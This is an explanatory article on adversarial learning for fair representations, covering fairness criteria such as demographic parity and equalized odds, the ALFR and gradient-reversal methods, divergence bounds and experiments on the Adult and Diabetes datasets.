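# Adversarial Learning for Fair Representations: Training Against a Classifier That Should Fail

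## What a fair representation is and which fairness criteria it can serve

Adversarial learning for fair representations is a machine-learning technique for making predictions about people that depend little, or not at all, on a characteristic such as sex, race or age. Lenders, employers, insurers and universities use statistical models to sort applicants, and models that learn from past records tend to reproduce the group differences in those records. To reduce this effect, developers train one neural network (a program that learns its calculations from examples) to produce an internal description, or representation, of each person from which a second network, the adversary, cannot predict the person's group. Researchers developed the method between 2016 and 2018, building on earlier research into what it means for a prediction to be fair between groups.

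A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan has an input, X, for each applicant, consisting of income, years in the current job, address and length of credit history. One part of the model, the encoder, turns X into a short list of numbers called the representation, Z. These numbers need not have names; one might rise with income and fall with missed payments. Another part, the predictor, uses Z to output a guess, Ŷ, at the label, Y, which is the true outcome in the bank's records. Y = 1 means that the applicant repays, and Ŷ = 1 means that the bank lends. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that should not influence the decision, here the applicant's sex. How much Z may reveal about A depends on which definition of fairness the bank adopts.

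### Why deleting the attribute fails

Removing sex from an application form, an approach called fairness through unawareness, fails because other inputs stand in for the missing one. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these inputs redundant encodings, though the more common word is proxies. Sometimes a single input is enough, such as the name on a résumé. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a combination of inputs, such as a person's browsing history, can also be a proxy. In lending, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations, as well as a less obvious example, length of credit history, which can be a proxy for age. Addresses have been used this way in redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or are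 people of color.

According to Sharma, lenders typically also remove the inputs they identify as proxies, and their models predict less well as a result. Credit history is useful to an underwriter even if it reveals something about age. Checking inputs one at a time can also miss combinations that reveal the group. Suppose half of each group answers yes to each of two yes-or-no questions. In one group the two answers always match, and in the other they always differ. Neither answer alone carries any information about the group, but the pair reveals it completely. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved more generally that an input that permits no discrimination alone can permit the maximum amount when combined with other inputs that are also harmless alone.

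Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, built a small simulation that assigns each person to group 0 or group 1 by coin flip. A hidden quantity is on average one unit higher in group 1. The model receives the group and a noisy measurement of that quantity, and the label depends on a separate noisy measurement of it. Ordinary training gave the group and the measurement equal weights of 0.7. Removing the group from the inputs does not help, because the measurement is still one unit higher on average in group 1. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model against an adversary, it learned a weight of 0.6 on the measurement and *minus* 0.6 on the group, which subtracts exactly the part of the measurement that came from group membership. The model therefore needed the protected attribute to cancel its influence.

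The same thing happens in representations that nobody trained for a particular decision. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) withheld age and income from survey and census data, then looked for them in the resulting representations. Their method, designed to expose such structure, produced a single axis with a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with the withheld attribute. None of the five more common methods they tested exceeded 0.44, so the strength of the leak depends a good deal on the method used to build the representation.

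### Cleaning the data for users whose aims are unknown

A bank that makes all its own decisions could leave the representation unchanged and correct the decisions with a separate adjustment after training, as Hardt and colleagues show. The case for making the representation fair is strongest when one party holds the data and another makes the decisions.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) takes its example from online advertising. A tracking network collected people's browsing history, location and shopping habits and assigned each person to one of 66 market segments, which Capital One used to choose which credit card to show. Dwork and colleagues call the network the data owner and the card company the vendor, a role more generally called the data user. They wanted to place the fairness requirement on the data owner, so that the user could pursue profit freely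 and nobody would have to trust it. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) turned this into a learning problem. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, learns a representation that keeps as much as possible about each person except group membership, and any number of users build classifiers on it. The data owner may not need to know what the users are predicting. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) describes an arrangement in which the owner learns the cleaning step from X and A alone, while the labels, such as the outcomes of previous loans, can stay with the user.

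In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues distinguish two kinds of user the owner should guard against. An indifferent user wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, while an adversarial user wants to discriminate. If the adversarial user cannot use Z to discriminate, the indifferent user cannot do so by accident. This is a demanding requirement for Z. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that users whose models are more powerful than the owner's may recover the attribute from data the owner believed was free of it.

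### Three criteria, and what each allows

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. An applicant is qualified if they would repay. In the first group (A = 0), 40 applicants are qualified, and in the second (A = 1), 20 are. These shares, 0.40 and 0.20, are the groups' base rates.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

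Demographic parity requires the decision Ŷ to be independent of the sensitive attribute A. It forbids any difference in approval rates between groups, whatever the cause, but places no condition on whom the bank approves within each group. Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants, of whom 40 in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. If the bank approved exactly those applicants, it would violate demographic parity, with a parity gap (the absolute difference between the approval rates) of 0.20. To comply, the bank might approve 30 people per group. It could approve 30 of the 40 qualified applicants in the first group, and all 20 qualified applicants plus 10 who would not repay in the second. The true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the bank approves, would then be 0.75 in the first group and 1 in the second.

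The main argument for parity is that it prevents proxies for A from producing different approval rates across groups. Dwork and colleagues, who criticize the criterion, grant that it neutralizes these redundant encodings of A, because if approvals are independent of A, knowing that someone received a loan gives no information about their group. Parity also doesn't use Y, which is an advantage where past prejudice has shaped the recorded outcomes.

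Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, it allows a bank to choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without malice when the bank has little data on one group. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which the bank approves unqualified members of a group to build a record that justifies refusing the group later. Second, parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups, and so forces errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove a lower bound on these errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

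Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as the alternative. The approval rate must be the same in both groups among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

This makes Ŷ independent of A given Y. The equation requires both groups to have equal true positive rates when y = 1 and equal false positive rates, the shares of unqualified people whom the bank approves, when y = 0. The bank with perfect foresight meets the criterion because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups. The criterion allows approval rates to differ when the difference comes from base rates, but it forbids using A, or a proxy for it, beyond what Y explains.

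Equal opportunity keeps only the half of that condition that concerns qualified people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Suppose the bank approves 30 qualified and 6 unqualified people in the first group, and 15 qualified and 4 unqualified in the second. The true positive rate is 0.75 in both groups, so equal opportunity holds. The false positive rates are 6 in 60 and 4 in 80, or 0.10 and 0.05, so equalized odds fails. Equalized odds would hold if the bank approved 8 unqualified people in the second group instead of 4.

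| Whom the bank approves | Approval rates (first, second) | True positive rates | False positive rates | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the qualified: 40 and 20 | 0.40, 0.20 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Equalized odds, equal opportunity |
| 30 and 30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.125 | Demographic parity |
| 36 and 19 | 0.36, 0.19 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.10, 0.05 | Equal opportunity |
| 36 and 23 | 0.36, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.10, 0.10 | Equalized odds, equal opportunity |

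No row meets all three, and a line of algebra explains why. A group's approval rate equals its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the rest. Under equalized odds the two groups share both rates, so the parity gap comes to

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates).

In the last row, the gap is 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13. When base rates differ, the gap closes only if the bank approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes its predictions useless for telling them apart.

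The argument for equalized odds is partly about incentives. Under this criterion, a bank that predicts badly for a small group cannot simply refuse most of that group. It has to give up accuracy for other groups or invest in better data, so the bank bears the consequences of poor prediction. The drawback is that everyone gets predictions only as good as those for the group that is hardest to predict. Meeting the criterion may also require a lottery, in which applicants who score between two cut-offs receive a loan with some fixed probability.

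Equal opportunity avoids the lottery and costs the lender less. But it does not constrain how a bank treats unqualified applicants, so the bank can be lenient towards those in one group and strict towards those in the other. Hardt and colleagues accept this weakness in their case study, where equal opportunity makes loans easier to get for minority applicants who will default.

That case study uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. The lender profits only from people whose chance of avoiding default is above 82%. One cut-off score for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted then had a much harder time qualifying than others did. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The order of these results matters more than their sizes,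 because Hardt and colleagues counted default on *any* account, which is far more common than default on a new loan, to show the differences between the criteria more clearly.

Both of their criteria depend on Y. If the records are biased, for example because a lender pursued late payers more aggressively in some neighbourhoods, equalized odds carries the bias forward. A deeper limit affects both these criteria and parity. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with identical statistics. In one, the best score relies on a feature such as the language a family speaks at home, which predicts repayment only through its link with race. In the other, it relies on wealth, which affects repayment directly. No test that uses only A, Y and the score can distinguish the two, so Hardt and colleagues recommend treating a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

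### From the representation to every classifier built on it

If a representation Z is independent of the group attribute A, every classifier that uses only Z satisfies demographic parity, for any task. A yes-or-no classifier of this kind assigns yes to some set of Z values. Because Z is independent of A, the two groups fall into that set equally often, so they receive a yes equally often. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) states this result as a theorem.

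An approximate version also holds, and Madras and colleagues rely on it. They define the test discrepancy of a yes-or-no classifier as the absolute difference between the two groups in how often it outputs yes. The largest test discrepancy that any classifier on Z can reach is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. If that distance is 0.05, no lender who uses Z alone can have a parity gap above 0.05, even if it tries to.

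Equalized odds transfers less well to new tasks. If Z is independent of A given Y, the same argument, applied separately to those who repay and those who do not, shows that every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds, but only with respect to that Y. Suppose a perfect encoder outputs a single digit, 1 for people who will repay and 0 for the rest. This is ideal for the loan decision. A savings bank then uses the same representation to predict who will keep an account open for a year. Suppose 50 people in each group would do so, including everyone who would repay a loan, which is 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second. The most accurate rule available is to predict yes when the digit is 1. Its true positive rates are 0.8 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, even though nobody intended to discriminate.

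A better encoder cannot fully remove this limitation. Lechner and colleagues proved that if two tasks on the same population differ, and the groups' base rates differ in at least one of them, no representation can both guarantee equalized odds and allow perfect prediction on both tasks. The theorem does not rule out representations that give up some accuracy.

Lechner and colleagues also showed that the parity guarantee holds only for the population on which the owner built the representation. For any classifier that approves some people and refuses others, one can assemble a new applicant pool in which it approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. Real applicant pools rarely shift that far, but they do change between branches, products and years, so certifying Z on last year's applicants does not guarantee parity for this year's.

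## Training an encoder against a classifier that should fail

To build a representation Z that is independent of A, the bank needs to measure how much Z reveals about A and reduce that amount during training. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used the adversary for both. They called the method adversarial learned fair representations (ALFR) and aimed for demographic parity.

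### Where the method came from

Edwards and Storkey trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of the early 1990s. In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (1992), Schmidhuber wanted a representation whose units, the individual numbers in it, were statistically independent. Each unit had its own predictor, a small network that learned to guess the unit's value from the others, and the units were trained to make those guesses as bad as possible. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues used a similar contest in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) to generate data such as images. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator learns to tell them apart from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguish their method from Schmidhuber's partly by saying that predictability minimization only adds a secondary training pressure to a network learning some other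 task. That description fits ALFR well, since its adversary supplies one term of a longer loss, but it does not fit Schmidhuber's own experiments, in which the contest was the whole objective.

The fairness method directly follows *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), which addresses domain adaptation. In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled data in one domain, such as film reviews, and must then work on unlabelled data in another, such as book reviews. One network learns to tell from the representation which collection a review came from, while the encoder learns a representation that prevents it from doing so. The fairness method uses the same setup, but the network tries to tell whether a person is a man or a woman.

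The rest of the loss follows Zemel and colleagues, who had no adversary. Their model, learned fair representations (LFR), places a fixed number of invented people, called prototypes, among the real ones. It assigns each person to every prototype with some probability, higher for nearer prototypes, and those probabilities are the representation. The loss is a weighted sum of the error in reconstructing X from the prototypes, the error in predicting Y, and the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, summed over prototypes. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the largest difference for any prototype was 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues then used the representation to predict age, a task it had not been trained for. Compared with a linear predictor on the raw inputs, accuracy was less than 7% lower and the parity gap was more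 than 97% lower.

Matching averages can still leave group membership recoverable, though. Suppose there are two prototypes. Every woman has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while half the men have 1 and 0 and the other half have 0 and 1. The averages agree, so the fairness term is zero, yet a rule that checks whether either probability exceeds 0.9 identifies everyone's sex. Linear classifiers cannot use that rule, and Zemel and colleagues' parity argument relies on a linear classifier. An adversary that is itself a neural network can learn such a rule, and training then penalizes the encoder for leaving it available.

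### Four networks and one loss

Besides the encoder, ALFR has a decoder, which rebuilds X from Z; a predictor, which estimates the probability that Y = 1; and an adversary, which estimates the probability that A = 1. The joint loss is

L = αC + βD + γE,

where α, β and γ are weights that the developer chooses, and

- C is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between X and the decoder's version of it;
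- D is the average of A log Adv(Z) + (1 − A) log(1 − Adv(Z)), where Adv(Z) is the adversary's probability for A = 1;
- E is minus the average of Y log Pred(Z) + (1 − Y) log(1 − Pred(Z)), where Pred(Z) is the predictor's probability for Y = 1.

For each person, D takes the logarithm of the probability that the adversary gave to that person's actual group. If the adversary gives 0.9 to the right group every time, D is log 0.9, or −0.11. If it answers 0.5 every time, D is −0.69. So a higher D means that Z reveals more about A, and training has to solve

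min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ),

with φ standing for the adversary's parameters and θ for those of the other three networks. The adversary's parameters affect only D, so the inner maximization amounts to finding the best available predictor of A. The outer minimization looks for the encoder, decoder and predictor that do best against it.

An encoder can minimize the D term alone by outputting the same Z for everybody. With two groups of equal size, the adversary's best output is then 0.5 for each person, and no encoder can force D any lower, because the adversary can always output 0.5 whatever Z is. But a constant Z is useless to a lender, since the decoder can return only the average applicant and the predictor must give everyone the same chance of repaying. The terms C and E discourage this solution, provided that α and γ are not too small relative to β.

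The owner can also adjust the weights for different uses. A bank with a single decision to make can set α to zero and drop reconstruction, while an owner who doesn't know what users will predict can set γ to zero and drop the label. Only E involves Y, so people without recorded outcomes can still contribute to C and D. Reconstruction makes it harder to remove A from Z because X contains proxies for A. For example, a decoder needs address information in Z to rebuild addresses accurately. But reconstruction also lets the owner share the rebuilt X instead of Z, and its columns can still be read as income or years in a job. Edwards and Storkey suggest this for regulated areas, where people need to interpret the model.

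### Alternating updates

In principle the adversary should reach its optimum before the encoder takes each step. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this for their own networks, because it costs too much computation and, on a finite dataset, the discriminator would overfit, meaning that it would learn accidents of the sample. They proposed a few discriminator steps for each generator step, and used one. Edwards and Storkey likewise take turns, as follows:

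1. Draw a small random batch of people, with their X, Y and A.
2. Compute Z for each of them, then the outputs of the decoder, predictor and adversary.
3. Compute C, D and E on the batch, and add them up to get L.
4. If it is the adversary's turn, change φ to φ + μ∇φL, where μ is the step size and ∇φL is the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest as φ changes. Leave θ alone.
5. If it is the other networks' turn, change θ to θ − μ∇θL. Leave φ alone.
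6. Switch turns and go back to the first step, until time runs out.

On the adversary's turn, the algorithm printed in the paper stores the new value of φ in θ, and on the other turn it stores the new value of θ in φ, so each turn would overwrite the wrong networks. It also writes the step size as α, which is already the weight on reconstruction. The minimax problem and the comments beside the code make the intended steps clear.

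As an example of an encoder update, suppose Z is a single number and the adversary computes its probability that A = 1 by applying the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, to w × Z. If w = 2 and an applicant has A = 1 and Z = 0.5, the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 0.73. The derivative of D with respect to Z is (1 − 0.73) × 2 = 0.54, which is positive, so the encoder lowers D by lowering Z. With β = 1 and a step of 0.1 taken directly on Z, Z falls to 0.45 and the adversary's probability falls to 0.71. For an applicant with A = 0, the derivative is negative and Z moves up, so the two groups approach each other. If w never changed, the groups would pass each other and separate again in the opposite order. The old adversary would then assign high probabilities to the wrong groups, but a new one could easily tell them apart. The adversary therefore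 has to keep learning throughout training.

Edwards and Storkey do not prove that alternation converges. They note that a solution of the minimax problem is a fixed point of the procedure and that it has worked well elsewhere, though the balance between the two sides can make training unstable.

### Gradient reversal

The other common implementation has no turns. Standard software for neural networks lowers a single loss by moving every parameter downhill. If a developer simply added the adversary's error, which is −D, to the predictor's error, the encoder would move downhill on both, and Z would come to reveal *more* about A. Ganin and colleagues avoid this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. When the network computes its outputs, the layer passes Z on unchanged. When the derivatives travel back from the loss to the earlier layers, it multiplies them by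 −1. The adversary, which sits after the layer, gets the ordinary gradient and learns to predict A. The encoder sits before the layer and gets the reversed one. In symbols, with F = −D for the adversary's error, the updates are

encoder: θ ← θ − μ(∂E/∂θ − λ ∂F/∂θ)

predictor: θ ← θ − μ ∂E/∂θ

adversary: φ ← φ − μλ ∂F/∂φ,

where each θ now means the parameters of the network named on that line. The weight λ does the job of β.

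The placement of λ affects how fast the adversary learns. In the updates above, λ scales both the encoder's reversed gradient and the adversary's own step, because Ganin and colleagues put it on the adversary's loss. An earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), puts λ inside the gradient reversal layer, which then multiplies the gradient by −λ, so λ doesn't scale the adversary's step. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses this form for fairness. Under plain gradient descent with λ = 0.01, putting λ on the loss, as in the 2015 version, slows the adversary a hundredfold, and the encoder may spend much of its training against an adversary that has barely learned anything. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent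 size, remove most of this difference.

The combined objective in the 2015 paper subtracts the adversary's error, even though the reversal layer already flips the sign of the gradient. Gradient descent on this objective would train the adversary to increase its error and the encoder to reduce it. Implementations should add the error instead, as Beutel and colleagues do.

Schmidhuber had done much the same in 1992. The predictors minimized exactly what the units maximized, so one backward pass gave the gradients for both after "flipping signs". His experiments gave the predictors a learning rate ten times that of the units. In the version that alternated between training the two, the predictors made five passes through the training data before each update of the units. Both choices keep the predictors close to their best, as the theory assumes.

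Gradient reversal is still in regular use. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes it as the typical way to suppress demographic information in representations of speech. A plain reversal layer treats every moment of a recording alike and can miss cues concentrated in a few of them, so newer variants direct the adversary's signal to those moments. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies the layer to automated hiring scores, with λ as a tunable setting.

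### What the adversary's error implies about the parity gap

Total variation distance, which limits the parity gap of every classifier on Z, requires a search over all possible classifiers. Edwards and Storkey use a narrower quantity that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had developed for domain adaptation. Choose a set H of yes-or-no classifiers, for example all linear ones, or all networks of a certain size. Assume H is symmetric, so that for every classifier in it, the classifier with the opposite answers is in it too. The H-divergence between the two groups' representations is twice the largest test discrepancy that any member of H can reach:

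d = 2 × max over h in H of |P(h(Z) = 1 | A = 0) − P(h(Z) = 1 | A = 1)|.

The bound follows as it does for total variation distance. If the bank's own decision rule belongs to H, its parity gap is one of the discrepancies over which the maximum runs. Hence

parity gap ≤ d / 2.

The adversary's error gives an estimate of d. If the adversary predicts "A = 1" for a share p₁ of the people in group 1 and a share p₀ of those in group 0, its error rates are 1 − p₁ and p₀. Let ε be the average of these two rates, so that p₁ − p₀ = 1 − 2ε. The classifier in H with the lowest ε has the largest p₁ − p₀, which by symmetry equals d / 2. If the best adversary in H is wrong about 45% of each group, no decision rule in H can have a parity gap above 0.10. The average must weight the two groups equally. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so an adversary that always predicts "man" is right 67%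 of the time, but its ε is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The bound covers only decision rules in H. Ganin and colleagues also require, for their own guarantee, that the adversary's set of classifiers include the predictor's. ALFR meets this condition for its own predictor, a logistic regression, because a small network of the adversary's type can reproduce any linear rule. Edwards and Storkey also say that the representations can be used with any classifier, but the bound does not cover a lender's model that is more powerful than the adversary.

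The bound also assumes the best classifier in H, whereas training produces whichever one gradient descent finds. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for most reasonable choices of H, so they use trained classifiers as an approximation, which worked well enough for their purposes. The approximation is not enough for a fairness guarantee, because a trained adversary shows only that the discrepancy is at least as large as the one it found, and the bank needs to know that the discrepancy is no larger than some amount. An adversary at chance level may mean that Z does not reveal the protected attribute, or that the adversary learned badly. The adversary also trains on log-loss instead of the error count in the bound, a choice that later work criticized.

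Then there is the step from the sample to the population. For two samples of m people each, Ben-David and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ the true divergence exceeds the measured one by at most

4 × √((v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are. (Edwards and Storkey's restatement drops the factor of 4.) For linear classifiers on a representation of ten numbers, v is 11. With 10,000 people per group and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 0.42, which adds 0.21 to the limit on the parity gap. That is more than the gap an ordinary model usually shows on Adult. Neural networks have a far larger v, and for them the formula guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes. The bound explains why training against an adversary should reduce the parity gap. It can't certify a particular model, which needs direct tests.

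### The experiments on Adult and Diabetes

Edwards and Storkey compared ALFR with LFR on two datasets. Adult has 45,222 people, with 102 attributes each in their version, and the protected attribute is sex. Diabetes has about 100,000 records from US hospitals, with 235 attributes each. Its label is whether the hospital readmitted the patient, and the protected attribute is race, reduced to whether the patient was recorded as Caucasian.

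Zemel and colleagues had ranked models by accuracy minus the parity gap. Edwards and Storkey generalized this to

accuracy − t × parity gap,

and let t run from 0, where only accuracy counts, to 3, where one point of parity gap costs as much as three points of accuracy. For each method they drew 100 random settings. In ALFR these varied the depth and width of the networks, with β anywhere from 0 to 50, γ from 0 to 10, and α fixed at 0.05. LFR had between 5 and 50 prototypes. At each t they picked the model with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They repeated all this on five random splits of each dataset, which gave five paired differences between the methods at every t.

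ALFR had the higher average score at every t on both datasets. On Adult, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero at most values of t. On Diabetes, it excluded zero only up to about t = 2, so there was no clear difference between the two methods at the largest weights on fairness. On Adult, as expected, the parity gap fell roughly linearly as β grew relative to γ, then levelled off.

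This is decent evidence that ALFR beat LFR under the same search budget, but it has weaknesses. Five random splits of one dataset share most of their people, so the five differences are not independent and the intervals are probably too narrow. LFR was also sensitive to its settings and often got stuck in training, which put it at a disadvantage in a random search. The score can also favor a useless model. Roughly three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that answers "no" for everybody has no parity gap and scores about 0.75 at every t. An ordinary network that Beutel and colleagues trained on Adult had an accuracy of 0.82 and a parity gap of 0.19, which gives a score of 0.63 at t = 1 and 0.25 at t = 3. The model that always answers "no" scores higher than this network once t passes about 0.4. High scores at large t therefore show little about how much useful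 information a representation keeps, and the comparison is most informative at small t.

The experiments also do not test the case that motivated the method. Every parity gap was measured on the predictor trained alongside the encoder. Edwards and Storkey did not train a new classifier to recover A from the finished representation or reuse the representation for another task, although Zemel and colleagues had done both with LFR.

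### Removing text from photographs

In their other experiment, Edwards and Storkey used the same adversarial training for privacy. They took 10,168 photographs of faces, converted them to 100 by 80 pixel greyscale images, and printed text at a random place on half of the training images. The protected attribute was whether an image contained text. There was no label to predict, so they dropped the predictor. The adversary's input was the reconstructed image. The model never trained on the same face with and without text. It trained on separate sets of marked and unmarked photographs, which are much easier to collect, though Edwards and Storkey did use 200 matched pairs to choose the settings. On the 49 test faces, the model replaced the text with plausible guesses at what was underneath, but zooming in revealed flaws. They judged the result by eye and gave no error figure for the test set.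 LFR could hardly have done this task, because it would have had to build every face as a blend of a few template images.

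## Choosing which examples the adversary sees

Edwards and Storkey computed the adversary's loss on the same batches of people as the rest of the loss. Beutel and colleagues gave the adversary its own sample, S, of people whose protected attribute the owner knows, while the predictor still learns from the full training data. S can be much smaller than the training data, and it can have a different mix of men and women, or of people who repay and people who default. They found that the mix of labels in S determines which fairness criterion the training enforces.

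### What each sample enforces

For a given S, the best possible adversary takes a representation z and outputs the share of people in S with that z who belong to group 1. It fails completely when this share is the same for every z, which happens exactly when Z has the same distribution in both groups within S. Training therefore removes information about A only for the kind of people in S.

Suppose S contains only people who repaid their loans (Y = 1). If the adversary fails, then

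P(Z = z | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Z = z | A = 1, Y = 1) for every z.

Every decision rule on Z then approves repayers from the two groups equally often, which is equal opportunity. The encoder can still represent defaulters from the two groups differently. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with a model that detects dangerous posts, where Y = 1 means a post is harmless and A is its topic. An adversary trained only on harmless posts discourages the model from treating a harmless post as dangerous because of its topic. The model can still learn that particular slurs make posts on a particular topic dangerous.

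If S contains only defaulters (Y = 0), the same argument gives equal false positive rates. Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train two adversaries to meet these conditions, one for each value of Y. They prove that if both adversaries fail completely, no classifier on Z has a parity gap larger than the difference in base rates.

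*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) uses a single adversary that receives Y along with Z and can apply a different rule to each class. The paper tests it on predicting the sentiment of tweets, with the writer's dialect as a stand-in for race. The fairness score is 100 when true positive rates are equal across groups. Among models allowed to lose up to 5% of accuracy, the score was 61.2 without an adversary, 92.9 with an ordinary one and 95.2 with one that receives Y. Average accuracy was 72.3%, 68.1% and 70.3% respectively. Over five runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points with the ordinary adversary and 0.5 with the one that receives Y, so the clearer benefit on this task was stability. On a second task, predicting occupations from biographies, the fairness score rose only from 62.0 to 63.7, a gain smaller than the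 standard deviation of either figure.

### Mixed data and demographic parity

Beutel and colleagues argue that when S contains both labels, the encoder must never reveal A, so predictions will satisfy demographic parity. This is right if S is a random sample of the population, but it can fail when the owner chooses how many people of each label and group to include. The following counterexample is not in their paper and uses only arithmetic.

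In the loan example, 40 of the 100 people in the first group repay and 20 of the 100 in the second, and the perfect encoder outputs 1 for repayers and 0 for the rest. If S contains 20 people from each of the four combinations of group and outcome, then half of the people with a 1 and half of those with a 0 belong to each group. The adversary can do no better than output 0.5 for everybody, so training does not push the encoder to change. Yet a bank that lends to everyone with a 1 approves 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second, a parity gap of 0.20.

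If S contained all 200 applicants, the digit would be informative about group membership. The first group includes 40 of the 60 people with a 1 and 60 of the 140 people with a 0, so the best adversary would give that group a probability of 0.67 when the digit is 1 and 0.43 when it is 0. Training would then push the encoder to hide part of the outcome.

In general, if P stands for the population and Q for the sample, the distribution of Z for group a within S is

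Q(z | A = a) = Σ P(z | A = a, Y = y) × Q(Y = y | A = a), summed over y = 0 and y = 1.

Parity in the population requires the groups to match on the same sum with P(Y = y | A = a) as the weights. The two requirements coincide when S keeps each group's base rate, and mixed data gives parity only under that condition. Sampling equal numbers of men and women leaves the base rates unchanged. Sampling equal numbers of repayers and defaulters changes them, and equalizing all four combinations of sex and repayment sets both groups' base rates to 0.5.

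An adversary trained on four equal cells enforces something closer to equalized odds. With both base rates at 0.5, it cannot use a lender's decisions to tell the groups apart if the true positive rate plus the false positive rate is the same in each. Rates of 0.8 and 0.3 in one group and 0.9 and 0.2 in the other would pass, although they violate equalized odds. But an adversary that sees z would miss such a violation only if the differences canceled at every value of z, which is unlikely. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) similarly expect that, apart from corner cases, features independent of A in balanced data will be independent of A given Y in the original data.

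Schrouff and colleagues also show that balancing can damage a method meant to enforce parity. They trained a language model to predict whether an Amazon review was helpful, and changed common words such as "the" to one of two odd spellings, which served as A. They penalized the difference between the two groups' predictions. On the original data, a medium or strong penalty kept accuracy steady across populations in which the spelling predicted helpfulness to different degrees. When they first balanced the whole training set on Y and A, a medium penalty made accuracy less steady, and accuracy was lower overall. Balancing had made the useful features of the text depend on A, so the penalty removed useful information too. They did not use an adversary, but an adversary that enforced independence on the same balanced data would remove the same information.

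### The experiments on Adult

Beutel and colleagues tested different samples on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. Zhao and Gordon give base rates of 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. (Beutel and colleagues print 16.5% for women. That figure would make women about 21% of the high earners, whereas they put the share at 15%.)

The encoder had one hidden layer of 128 units. S contained 2,000 people except when Beutel and colleagues varied its size, and the predictor and the adversary each received batches of 32 for 100,000 steps. They varied λ, ran every setting 10 times and averaged the results. They set the cut-off for a positive prediction so that the share of people predicted to be high earners matched the share of high earners in the training data. The network without an adversary had the accuracy of 0.82 and parity gap of 0.19 mentioned earlier. Its true positive rates for men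 and women differed by 0.0589, and its false positive rates differed by 0.1076.

The mix of labels in the adversary's sample had roughly the predicted effect. A sample of high earners did the most to equalize true positive rates, and a sample of low earners did the most to equalize false positive rates. A sample with equal numbers of each reduced all three gaps.

Equalized odds would also have reduced the parity gap, so the smaller gap does not show that the mixed sample enforced parity. Their cut-off produces about as many false positives as false negatives, so an accuracy of 0.8233 implies an overall true positive rate of about 0.63 and a false positive rate of about 0.12. A model with those rates in both groups would have a parity gap of (0.63 − 0.12) × (0.310 − 0.113), or 0.10, roughly half the original. Their balanced mixed sample had equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers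 of high and low earners. If they also balanced sex within each income level, this sample was the four-cell sample in the counterexample.

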